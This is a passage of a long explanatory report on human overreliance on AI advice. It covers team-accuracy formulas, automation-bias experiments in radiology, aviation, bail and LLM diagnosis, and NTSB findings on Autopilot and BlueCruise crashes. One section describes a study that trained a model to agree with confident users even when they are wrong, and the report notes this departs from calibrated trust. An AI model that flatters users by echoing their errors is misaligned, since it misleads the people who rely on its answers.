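The formula treats all errors as equal, although a missed fracture is usually worse than a false alarm. Users may also handle positive and negative results differently, which a single figure for *r* would hide. *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception*, a July 2025 study, tested a model that looks for a type of bowel obstruction on children's X-rays. The AI alone caught 81.7 percent of cases. Three radiologists caught 49.7 percent unaided and 47.6 percent with the AI's help, so they must have rejected many correct alarms. But they correctly cleared 93 percent of healthy children with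 the AI's help, compared with 77.1 percent unaided and 81.7 percent for the AI alone.

A good team of person and AI should outperform both the AI and the unaided person. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives the conditions for this on yes-or-no questions, assuming that the final decision always follows an answer on which the person and the AI agree. Under that assumption, the team outperforms both if and only if, when the two disagree, the one the final decision sides with is right more often than not. This must hold separately for the cases decided in the person's favor and those decided in the AI's.

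Campagner and colleagues then looked at seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer, and made a final decision. The team beat both the clinician and the AI in three of them. Their counts allow the formula to be tried on real decisions:

| Study | a | r | c | Team | Clinicians alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal X-rays, real AI | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
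| Knee MRI, simulated AI | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

The knee radiologists corrected two-thirds of the AI's errors, a larger share than the doctors using Model B corrected. The radiologists still did worse than the AI because they rejected a fifth of its correct answers.

Campagner and colleagues attribute the four failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI wears down people's readiness to correct it. Their own counts suggest that the larger loss came from underreliance. In those four studies, clinicians whose first answer was wrong kept it against a correct AI in 59 to 84 percent of cases, while those whose first answer was right gave it up for a wrong AI in only 9 to 15 percent. The underreliance may have arisen because clinicians had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's.

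### Training a model for its user

Model B's advantage depends on whether doctors can tell when it is wrong, and developers can help them do so without making the model more accurate. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AIs that each answered correctly 66 percent of the time but differed in how well their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, each 0.1 increase in this ability added about two percentage points to the advantage that a person and an AI working together had over the better of the two alone.

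Developers can also change what the model learns. Standard training rewards a model for putting a high probability on the right answer and weights every case equally. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, replaced this target with a team's expected score. Their imagined user sees a recommendation with a confidence level, and either accepts it or solves the case alone. A right decision adds one point, a wrong one subtracts a point, and solving a case alone subtracts half a point for effort. A user who is always right when working alone therefore scores 0.5 per case. Accepting the recommendation has an expected score at least that high only if the model is at least 75 percent confident, since 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

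When the model's confidence is too low for the user to accept its answer, its accuracy does not matter, because the user will solve the case anyway. Training can therefore give up accuracy on these cases to get more right answers that the user will accept.

Bansal and colleagues tested the method on two artificial datasets and four real ones, which covered lending, credit risk, reoffending and deaths in hospital. On the hospital data, a simple model's accuracy fell from 88.1 to 87.7 percent, while the team's expected score rose from 0.694 to 0.760. But the expected score relies on the model's own probabilities. When the researchers counted the points the team would actually have earned, the score fell from 0.800 to 0.765, and it also fell on the other three real datasets. They described this mismatch as a basic problem for the method.

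On the credit-risk data, the standard model was 73 percent accurate, but the expected score of the user and model together was 0.487, below the 0.5 the user would have scored alone. A model trained to maximize their joint score was never confident and left every case to the user, because under the assumptions used, the user did best without the model's advice.

The experiments by Bansal and colleagues had no human participants and assumed a user who accepts every confident recommendation without checking it. The paper warns that this behavior could be dangerous in real settings, where a model can be confident and wrong. It is good evidence that the most accurate model is not necessarily the best one for a person to work with, but weaker evidence that developers know how to train a better one.

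A more recent attempt had modest success. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) used an image task with ten categories, five of everyday objects and five of dog breeds, and simulated people's answers using data from a pilot study. People alone scored 65.1 percent. A standard model scored 69.9 percent alone and 69.1 percent with a simulated person. A model trained for the team scored 65.0 percent alone and 70.9 percent with a simulated person.

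Amin and colleagues assumed that people who feel sure ignore an AI that contradicts them. They therefore trained one model to agree with people where people are confident and another to be accurate where people are unsure, and displayed the answer of whichever model was more confident. The human-AI team's accuracy rose to 75.1 percent. With the agreeing model alone, it was 60.7 percent, lower than that of people working unaided. This approach gains trust partly by agreeing with people, even when they are wrong, which is far from the calibrated trust that Lee and See recommended.

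### How often the team wins

The results of individual experiments conflict, so the best evidence comes from pooling them. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, nearly all of them before generative AI was in wide use. Each measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. To compare tasks scored in different ways, the researchers expressed the differences as Hedges' g, which measures a gap in standard deviations.

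Teams of people and AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than the better of the person and the AI, by 0.23. The result depended heavily on which was stronger alone. Where people outperformed the AI, the team beat both by 0.46, but where the AI outperformed people, the team did worse than the AI by 0.54.

One experiment in the collection kept the interface and the AI's accuracy the same and changed only the task. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent, and people working with the AI 69 percent. When identifying birds, the figures were 81, 73 and 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In the formula, their *c* and *r* are both higher.

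The effect also depended on the task. It was negative when teams chose between fixed options (−0.27) and seemed positive when they created something, such as a text or an image (0.19), though the positive result might be due to chance. Explanations and confidence scores, which many developers add to help users, made no significant difference on average.

A newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers only generative AI. It used AI agents to find studies and extract the results, and had collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers by late October. Human-AI teams again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 comparisons because few researchers had tested the AI by itself, and the human checks on the agents' work were also small. Still, the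 two analyses found the same pattern in almost entirely separate sets of studies on different kinds of AI.

Some human-AI teams do better than the alternatives, even though such teams do worse on average. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) tested people who used a language model and a conventional planning algorithm to decide how much stock to order. They scored about 10 percent higher than the better of two alternatives, a person with the algorithm and the language model with the algorithm. In *A Versatile Foundation Model for AI-enabled Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), mid-level and senior radiologists who used an AI to grade mammograms scored 56.4 and 55.0 percent, respectively, on a combined measure of accuracy, while the AI alone scored 52.9 percent. Only six radiologists took part in that study.

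The evidence also favours keeping the doctor involved when the fracture tool is used. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging*, a 2026 review, found that AI alone was not consistently better than experienced specialists, especially on subtle or complex fractures. Doctors who used AI as an aid missed fewer fractures, with little change in false alarms.

### The argument for leaving the person out

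The case for model-driven design is strong where the model is clearly better than its users, because a person who can overrule it may make the results worse. In the prostate study, Twilt and colleagues measured how well readers ranked patients with significant cancer above those without it, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Readers scored 0.882 unaided and 0.916 with the AI, while the AI alone scored 0.947. A company that only compared doctors with and without its tool would correctly report an improvement, but it would miss that the AI alone was more accurate than doctors using it.

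Skill does not guarantee good use of AI either. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave 227 professional radiologists chest X-rays to diagnose, with and without predictions from an AI that was more accurate than 78 percent of them. The predictions improved diagnoses when the AI was very confident but worsened them when it was uncertain, and on average there was no improvement. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight. They also treated its prediction as independent evidence, although it was based on the same image they had seen. The researchers concluded that, unless people can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help.

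Better models strengthen this argument. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, ran an online fact-checking experiment with GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. The best arrangement let the AI decide when it was confident and sent the rest to people. In an August 2026 update, they estimated the effect of using the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol. With that model, the best arrangement still sent some statements to people, but it was only negligibly more accurate than leaving everything to the AI. The participants were members of the public, so the results may not apply to professional fact-checkers.

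One reason to keep a person involved anyway is that people may know things the model does not. In the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists improved when they received the patient's clinical history. Privacy law and practical obstacles make that history hard to use in training an AI. This reason could weaken as developers gain access to such records.

Another is that conditions change. A model's test accuracy holds for cases like those in the test, and only 74 of the 360 prostate scans came from a hospital that was new to the system. Suppose a fracture model is right 97 percent of the time, and doctors keep 96 percent of its right outputs and correct half of its wrong ones. The doctors then lower accuracy to 94.6 percent. If the hospital buys a new scanner and the model's accuracy falls to 80 percent, doctors who keep and correct outputs at the same rates raise it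 to 86.8 percent.

With these numbers, the doctors improve overall accuracy only if more than about a quarter of all cases come from the bad period, and few hospitals would tolerate that for long. The better argument for keeping the doctors is that one of them may notice a run of errors and have the tool switched off. Software can also monitor for errors, but it often has to wait for confirmed diagnoses.

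Both arguments assume that doctors keep checking, but their behaviour changes with experience. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced a tool that detects blood clots in the lungs. They rejected 30 percent of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12 percent by the second year. They may have learned that the tool was usually right, or stopped looking as carefully. Either way, a company that measured *r* and *c* before release would have had the wrong figures by the second year.

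Rights to a human decision, such as those in EU data protection law, do not depend on how accurate the software is. A person refused a loan may have good reason to want a human to hear their objection, even if the software makes fewer mistakes than a human would.

Accountability is a more open question. Bansal and colleagues worried that users who accept confident recommendations without thinking would pass responsibility to a system that cannot bear it. But someone can still be accountable for errors if a doctor does not review every scan. The draft AI Act that Urquhart and colleagues studied spread legal duties among providers, importers, distributors and users. A hospital could let software read scans alone and accept liability for the results. Whether this would satisfy patients and courts may matter as much as the software's accuracy.

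## When people follow wrong advice: the experiments

A company can't calculate *c*, the share of a model's wrong outputs that users correct, from the model's test results. Some researchers measure it by planting errors in the advice that participants receive, which allows tighter comparisons. Others study the mistakes a real system makes, which are closer to what users will encounter at work.

### An aid that watches the gauges

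*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared how people performed a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. They had to press a button when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on the map.

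Half of the students had the aid, which announced events and indicated which button to press. The researchers warned them that it could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always accurate. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for six others.

Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events, and students with it missed 2.44. The aid gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

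Students who had the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for the others. A manufacturer that looked only at the total score would have missed the new errors that came with the aid.

The students estimated that the aid announced about 81 percent of events, when it actually announced 94 percent. People can evidently follow a system too readily while underrating it, which is another reason not to measure overreliance by asking users how much they trust a product.

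### Wrong suggestions about medical images

Much of the later research concerns doctors who read images. Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, tested several ways of presenting a neural network's output to people diagnosing skin lesions, including a list of the probability of each possible diagnosis. Springer Nature Communities' *Human and artificial intelligence make a great team*, the researchers' own account of the work, describes how they simulated a faulty system. Where the network favoured the right diagnosis, they switched the probabilities so that a random wrong one ranked highest. Both novices and experts were then less accurate than they had been without AI.

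In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which made the system seem reliable. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
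|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The effect size exceeded 0.9 in all three groups, on a scale that ends at 1. The gaps probably overstate the harm, because the study compared wrong advice with right advice. Without any advice, some radiologists would have misgraded the images that came with right suggestions, and some would have misgraded the images that came with wrong ones. Comparing advised readers with unaided readers, as Tschandl and colleagues did, measures harm better. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, describes a similar result from a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals, whose accuracy with wrong AI recommendations fell significantly below their baseline.

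Software can also mislead people by failing to mark a problem. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with ten mammogram readers from Britain's public breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They examined 60 cases without AI, then examined the same cases six weeks later with a commercial tool that marks suspicious regions. The cases included 14 cancers that the tool had failed to mark. The readers' median detection rate for these cancers fell from 71 percent without the tool to 39 percent with it. Eye tracking showed slightly fewer fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) with the tool, at 0.44 per second compared with 0.47 without it.

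The same readers correctly cleared 39 percent of the 14 healthy cases that the tool had wrongly marked, up from 21 percent without it. This makes the study harder to interpret, because every reader did the unaided round first. In the second round they missed more cancers and cleared more healthy women, which is also what would happen if they had simply become less willing to recall anybody. The change in fixations is some evidence that readers paid less attention to the unmarked images, but the change is small. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes the work as a pilot study and reports that the researchers called for caution.

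### Scores that predict behaviour

A radiologist can look at the image again, but a person who receives a prediction about someone's future has less to check it against. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019), members of the public recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, predicted how risky it would be to release a defendant before trial or to approve a loan. Some had help from a risk score.

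For the trial cases, the researchers built the score from the records of 47,141 defendants whom American courts had released. About 30 percent had been rearrested or failed to appear in court. The score used five facts about each defendant, including age and the number of earlier arrests. Its errors arose naturally, because nobody can predict such behaviour perfectly from five facts.

The score improved participants' accuracy in almost every version of the experiment. But participants could not judge the score's accuracy or their own, and they did not adjust their reliance to its performance. In Lee and See's terms, their trust had poor resolution. They also responded to the score in racially biased ways. A team that measured only overall accuracy would again have missed these problems.

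### Wrong advice from a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group received the recommendations unaltered. For the other group, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six.

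Reviewers who did not know each physician's group scored the reasoning behind each diagnosis. The group with unaltered advice averaged 84.9 percent and the group with flawed advice 73.3 percent. The difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of the first group's cases and 76.1 percent of the second's. If the errors did not lower scores in the three cases where the advice was sound, they lowered scores in the other three by an average of about 28 points. About 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been larger.

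As in the mammography study, every participant received advice, so the trial can't show whether physicians did worse with flawed recommendations than they would have with none. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with a newer model, also planted errors in three of six cases. Both groups received the errors because the trial was testing a remedy for automation bias.

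Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built a system called CORA that searches medical texts and answers questions with citations. They planted no errors in its answers. Forty-six physicians in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 questions, first alone. They then saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether the sources supported the answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They changed a wrong answer to a right one in 110 of 736 decisions, and a right answer to a wrong one in 23.

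In 48 decisions, the physician's first answer was right and CORA's was wrong, and the physician kept the right answer in 31 of them, or about 65 percent. In 171 decisions, the physician's first answer was wrong and CORA's was right, and the physician switched to CORA's answer in 64 percent. The rates of overreliance and underreliance were therefore similar, at about 35 and 36 percent.

Physicians who thought that at least one cited source supported CORA's wrong answer kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 decisions, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no support. But the groups are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. A physician already leaning toward CORA's answer may have been more likely to see support in its sources.

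### When the system is usually right

According to the attention account of complacency, overreliance should grow as a product becomes more reliable. Dratsch and colleagues may have encouraged it by opening their test with ten correct suggestions. But a product doesn't have to be nearly perfect for people to overrely on it. Skitka's students followed an aid whose instructions were wrong 6 percent of the time, Dratsch's radiologists followed one that was wrong for 30 percent of the later images, and the physicians in Pakistan followed a chatbot that was wrong in half of the cases.

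None of these experiments gave similar people the same task with different error rates, so they can't show how quickly users' checking declines as a system improves. Green and Chen's participants did not adjust their reliance on the score at all to match how well it performed. If users generally behave that way, a better model makes fewer errors without making each remaining error more dangerous.

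How a system uses its information may matter as much as how often it is right. In 2014, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues pooled 18 experiments on the "degree of automation", meaning how much of a task the system takes over, from gathering information to choosing and carrying out an action. With more automation, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall, but when the automation failed, people performed worse and had a poorer grasp of the situation. These losses were most likely once a system moved from helping people analyse information to selecting an action for them.

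The experiments in that meta-analysis predate modern language models, but newer work gives some support for the same boundary. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) summarises experiments in which systems that gave direct answers led to more reliance over time than systems that supported people's own deliberation. A tool that sets out a patient's test results would fall on the safer side of that boundary, unlike one that names the disease.

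### Time pressure and workload

Managers often buy AI to save time, but none of these experiments varied the time available, so they offer little evidence on how haste affects reliance. The physicians in the 2025 trial had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case and still did much worse with flawed advice, so overreliance can occur without a severe deadline. Spatola argues that productivity targets and scarce time encourage people to accept outputs routinely. That is plausible, but the article is an opinion piece and gives no figures for time pressure.

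Workload has better support, mainly from the older experiments on competing tasks that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed. Skitka's students also did several tasks at once, and the joystick task needed the most constant attention. But an aid does not necessarily reduce workload. Students with the aid found the experiment as difficult as those without it, and they followed the moving target no better.

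Prompts can add work. In the British mammography study, readers spent a median of 25 seconds on cases with no visible prompts and 34 seconds on cases with four or more. If designers respond to missed cancers by making the software mark more regions, readers may have too little time for the rest of the image.

### Inexperience

Several small studies found that experienced people are less likely to follow an AI's false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. An aneurysm is a weak, bulging spot in a blood vessel, and on some scans the AI had marked a harmless feature as one. Inexperienced readers rated 63 percent of these scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23 percent with it. Among moderately experienced readers, the figure fell from 60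 to 47 percent. Very experienced readers rated 63 percent as unremarkable both times.

Dratsch and colleagues also found that wrong suggestions swayed less experienced radiologists more. Their measure of how far a wrong suggestion pulled grades upwards, towards cancer, was 4.0 for inexperienced radiologists, 2.4 for moderately experienced ones and 1.2 for very experienced ones. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) used written breast-imaging cases and found that the odds of automation bias were about a tenth as high in the more highly trained group. That study was also small, and its participants saw no images.

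Experience offers less protection in other conditions. The very experienced radiologists in the 2023 study still graded fewer than half of the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong. In the study by Tschandl and colleagues, wrong advice misled experts as well as novices. The most serious exception is errors of omission. The readers who missed the unmarked cancers had a median of 14 years in the job, and research has found that experienced pilots can be more prone to such errors than their juniors. Experts can recognise that a false alarm marks a harmless feature, but without an alarm they may never look closely enough to use that knowledge.

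Releasing a risky product only to senior staff would therefore not solve the problem. A company should expect junior users to accept more false alarms than senior users do, and should test whether senior users catch what the system fails to flag.

### Output that is hard to verify

*Cognitive reshaping*, a 2026 review of healthcare studies, reports that people follow wrong advice more often when checking it takes more effort, as one would expect. The physicians who used CORA had the apparent advantage of sources they could read, but when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, they mostly gave up their own. A citation that users can open helps only if they can tell whether it supports the claim, and a loosely relevant article may be worse than none.

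Making advice easy to check is not enough either. Students in Skitka's experiment could check each instruction by glancing at a gauge on the same screen, which they knew was accurate, but they still followed nearly two-thirds of the wrong instructions. Even a glance took attention away from the joystick they were controlling, and they may have seen no need to look. This is a problem for any product whose safety depends on users clicking a "view source" link.

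An AI's fluent language could make its errors harder to notice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, called this concern plausible, but none of the studies it examined tested it directly. Adding explanations does not reliably help. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium* (2026), biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy even when they came with visual explanations.

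### Weak accountability

The students in Skitka's experiment who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. This suggests that people check more if they have to answer for the result. Mosier, Skitka, Heers and a colleague tested this in 1998 with professional pilots in a simulated cockpit. The accountability demands the researchers imposed had no significant effect on performance, but pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors.

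The second result came from a post hoc analysis, so careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable. It is therefore weak evidence that having staff sign for each decision would reduce overreliance. Pilots in the study also tended to remember seeing confirming signals that had never appeared, so a reviewer may sincerely but wrongly say that the evidence supported the machine.

Adding a second person can dilute responsibility. In another experiment in Skitka's report, 144 students worked either alone or in pairs. The co-pilots had to help monitor the instruments while solving arithmetic problems. Pairs did no better than individuals. Across the whole experiment, individuals and pairs missed an average of 1.85 out of six events and followed 3.25 out of six wrong instructions. It is unclear whether the co-pilots relied on their partners, relied on the aid, or had too much arithmetic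 to do.

### Long habituation

Skitka's students used their aid for little more than an hour, while a radiologist may use the same software for years. Short experiments can at most reproduce the early part of such long use. In Spatola's research, earlier reliance on the system made people less able to detect even obvious errors when it later gave wrong guidance. Over time, the radiologists Goldsmith-Pinkham followed also rejected fewer of the blood clots their tool flagged.

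The opposite also happens. Green and Chen cite research on judges in Kentucky and Virginia, who often overrode risk scores that recommended release and relied on them less over time. One possible explanation is that radiologists soon learn whether a marked clot was real, whereas judges may face public anger for releasing the wrong defendant and seldom find out when they detain the wrong one. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) makes recommendations for experiments that follow people as they use an algorithm many times. Until more researchers run such experiments, a maker can't assume that results from a single session will hold a year later.

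### Studies that found little automation bias

Some trials under more realistic conditions found few harmful errors. In a randomised crossover trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), each pathologist examined lung samples both with and without AI. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Accuracy fell after AI advice in 32 observations, and only 12 met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error.

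Twelve in 5,264 is about 0.2 percent, but that rate is low largely because the model was accurate. Measured against the 120 wrong predictions, the rate is one in ten. That is still far below what the mammography experiment would suggest, and closer to the rates in several of the diagnostic studies that Campagner and colleagues examined.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients and physicians. The researchers tried to tell from physicians' notes whether the chatbot had assisted the consultation, and did little better than chance. They also found no significant differences in diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans. Physicians evidently did not copy the chatbot's assessments wholesale. The trial shows less about how they would respond to a wrong assessment, because physicians who ignored the chatbot would write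 much the same notes as those who used it only to confirm a view.

Too little reliance is also common. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did very well alone. The problem in that trial was more likely that physicians did not use correct advice than that they followed wrong advice. The conflicting results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply do whatever a computer tells them, but they make sense if automation bias varies with the task, the user and the form of the advice.

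### What these designs cannot show

Most experiments contain far more errors than a working product would, because researchers need enough of them to study. *Augmentation or erosion?* makes this point about the mammography study, in which a simulated AI gave 12 wrong suggestions out of 40. By the formula for team accuracy, the inexperienced radiologists would be right about 62 percent of the time when 30 percent of suggestions were wrong (0.70 × 79.7 + 0.30 × 19.8). If they behaved the same way with a system that was wrong 3 percent of the time, they would be right about 78 percent of the time (0.97 × 79.7 + 0.03 × 19.8). The experiment measures what happens when a suggestion is wrong, so a hospital still needs its own figure for how often that happens.

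However, the radiologists might not behave in the experiment as they do at work. People who notice many errors in one sitting may become suspicious, so the experiment would understate how often they would follow a rare error at work. Participants who know they are in a study may also assume that the researchers chose the advice for good reason, which would make the experiment overstate it. Researchers cannot tell from planted errors which way the results are biased.

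The tasks are also simpler than the work they represent. A written case contains only the facts its author thought relevant, whereas a doctor can examine the patient again, order another test or ask a colleague, and so has more chances to catch an error. Real work also includes interruptions and hours of routine cases, which can make errors easier to miss.

Finally, accepting a wrong diagnosis in a laboratory harms nobody. Real consequences may make people more careful, but they may also make agreeing with the system seem safer, since a professional may have to justify overriding correct software more than following incorrect software. Researchers cannot test this by planting dangerous errors in real care. A company can get closer to real conditions by testing its own users on their usual tasks, with errors the product actually makes, and recording what they would have decided without it.

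The ratings below concern the direction of each effect. The evidence does not support a single figure that a design team could apply to a new product.

| Condition | Effect on overreliance | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| System is usually right | Probably increases it | Moderate for monitoring tasks, weak for AI advice. The experiments above did not vary the error rate |
| System selects an action instead of only presenting information | Worsens performance when the system fails | Strong for older automation, limited for AI |
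| Time pressure | Probably increases it | Weak. Overreliance also occurs without a severe deadline |
| High workload | Increases it, especially errors of omission | Moderate, mostly from older experiments in which people had several tasks at once |
| Inexperience | Increases errors of commission; no clear effect on errors of omission | Moderate. Several medical studies agree, but most are small |
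| Output that is hard to verify | Probably increases it; a misleading citation may do the same | Moderate, mostly from associations |
| Weak accountability | May increase it, but imposing accountability did not reduce errors among pilots | Weak |
| Long habituation | Probably increases it in some settings; reliance fell among some judges | Weak, with few long studies and mixed results |

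## When overreliance has caused harm in real use

Accident investigators, courts and public inquiries start from a harm and trace its causes. They see consequences that can't be created in a laboratory, where experimenters plant an error and count how many people follow it. However, they see only cases that ended badly. To compare these cases, we can ask who relied on the system, whether that person could have caught the error, what in the design discouraged checking, and how firmly the evidence ties the harm to overreliance.

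### The Mountain View crash

Car crashes are among the best-documented cases because the vehicles record much of what they and their drivers do. In partial driving automation (Level 2), the car steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road and must be ready to take over at any moment. Bainbridge described much the same job in control rooms.

On 23 March 2018, a software engineer was driving to work through Mountain View, California, using Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system. Where an exit lane split off to the left, the car steered into the paved triangle between the two roads, sped up from about 63 to 71 miles per hour and hit the end of a concrete barrier, killing the driver. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, published its findings in *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle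 Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020).

The driver was relying on Autopilot to keep the car in its lane while he most likely played a game on his phone. Phone logs showed that the game was open when the car crashed, and that it had been in use while Autopilot was on during his commute on each of the four previous days.

The driver could have caught the error, because he had done so before. Data from the car pointed to two similar swerves near the same spot, on 27 February and 19 March. Both times he had his hands on the wheel and steered back within two seconds. On 19 March he texted a friend that Autopilot had almost led him to hit the median again. He knew that the system made this mistake, and roughly where, but he still was not watching four days later. His case is discouraging for rules that rely on making users aware of a system's limits.

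Autopilot's design made it easy to stop watching the road. The system judged attention by the small forces that a driver's hands put on the steering wheel, which don't show where the driver is looking. In that morning's conditions, it gave a first visual warning only after three minutes without such force. The driver received warnings earlier in the trip but none in the last 15 minutes, although his hands left the wheel several times for more than ten seconds. Tesla's owner's manual contained more than 50 warnings about Autopilot's limits, and each time drivers switched it on, a message told them to keep their hands on the wheel.

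The NTSB named overreliance in its finding of probable cause, together with the system's limitations and the driver's distraction. People also use phones in cars without Autopilot, so nobody can be sure how he would have behaved in an ordinary car. A damaged crash cushion in front of the barrier also contributed to his death. Another car had crushed it 11 days earlier, and the state had not yet replaced it. The driver of that car hit the cushion at more than 75 miles per hour and survived. The investigators concluded that the Tesla driver would most likely have survived too if the cushion had been working.

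They also asked Tesla for any analysis of how drivers behaved with Autopilot on. Tesla's lawyer replied that the company had none, and that it formed its views from engineering experience, customer complaints, social media and reviews of incidents.

### Five more crashes

The Mountain View report also reviewed three other Autopilot crashes. In March 2026 the NTSB reported on two more crashes, both involving BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). The NTSB cited the driver's overreliance in all six crashes, including Mountain View.

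| Crash | System | What the car hit | Deaths | Other causes the NTSB named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, Florida, May 2016 | Autopilot | Lorry crossing the road | Tesla driver | Lorry driver failed to give way; design let the driver disengage for long periods |
| Culver City, California, January 2018 | Autopilot | Parked fire engine | None | Design let the driver disengage |
| Mountain View, California, March 2018 | Autopilot | Damaged crash cushion | Tesla driver | System limitations; phone game; weak monitoring of the driver |
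| Delray Beach, Florida, March 2019 | Autopilot | Lorry crossing the road | Tesla driver | Lorry driver failed to give way; Tesla did not limit use to suitable roads; weak federal oversight |
| San Antonio, Texas, February 2024 | BlueCruise | Car stopped in its lane | Driver of the stopped car | Distraction, probably by the navigation screen; system could not detect the stopped car |
| Philadelphia, Pennsylvania, March 2024 | BlueCruise | Two cars stopped in their lane | Drivers of both stopped cars | Alcohol; phone; speed; Ford's weak control of speed |

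The two Florida crashes were nearly identical. Tesla had designed Autopilot for divided highways without crossing traffic, but drivers could switch it on almost anywhere it detected lane markings. After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked six carmakers to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Five described the steps they were taking, but Tesla did not reply. Tesla later told investigators that the driver decides where the system is suitable. Parasuraman and Riley would probably have attributed the second death as much to Tesla's decision to leave that choice to drivers as to the driver's inattention.

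BlueCruise seems to fix only part of the weakness found at Mountain View. It lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some roads and uses a camera to follow their gaze, but the investigators found two gaps in this monitoring. A brief glance at the road reset the timer for the distraction warning, so the San Antonio driver could keep returning to the screen. The camera also could not distinguish a look at the road from a look at a phone held in the same line of sight.

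According to the NTSB, both Ford drivers had adequate opportunity to see and avoid the stationary cars. Drivers just ahead of them had swerved in time. Ford pointed out that the investigation had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*, CNN). That is compatible with the criticism, which was about how Ford had designed the system.

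The evidence of overreliance is stronger in the San Antonio crash, where investigators ruled out that the Ford driver was intoxicated. The Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol, and cannabis may have worsened her impairment. She was also driving about 27 miles per hour over the limit in a work zone at three in the morning, and might well have crashed in a car without automation.

### The Autopilot investigation and recall

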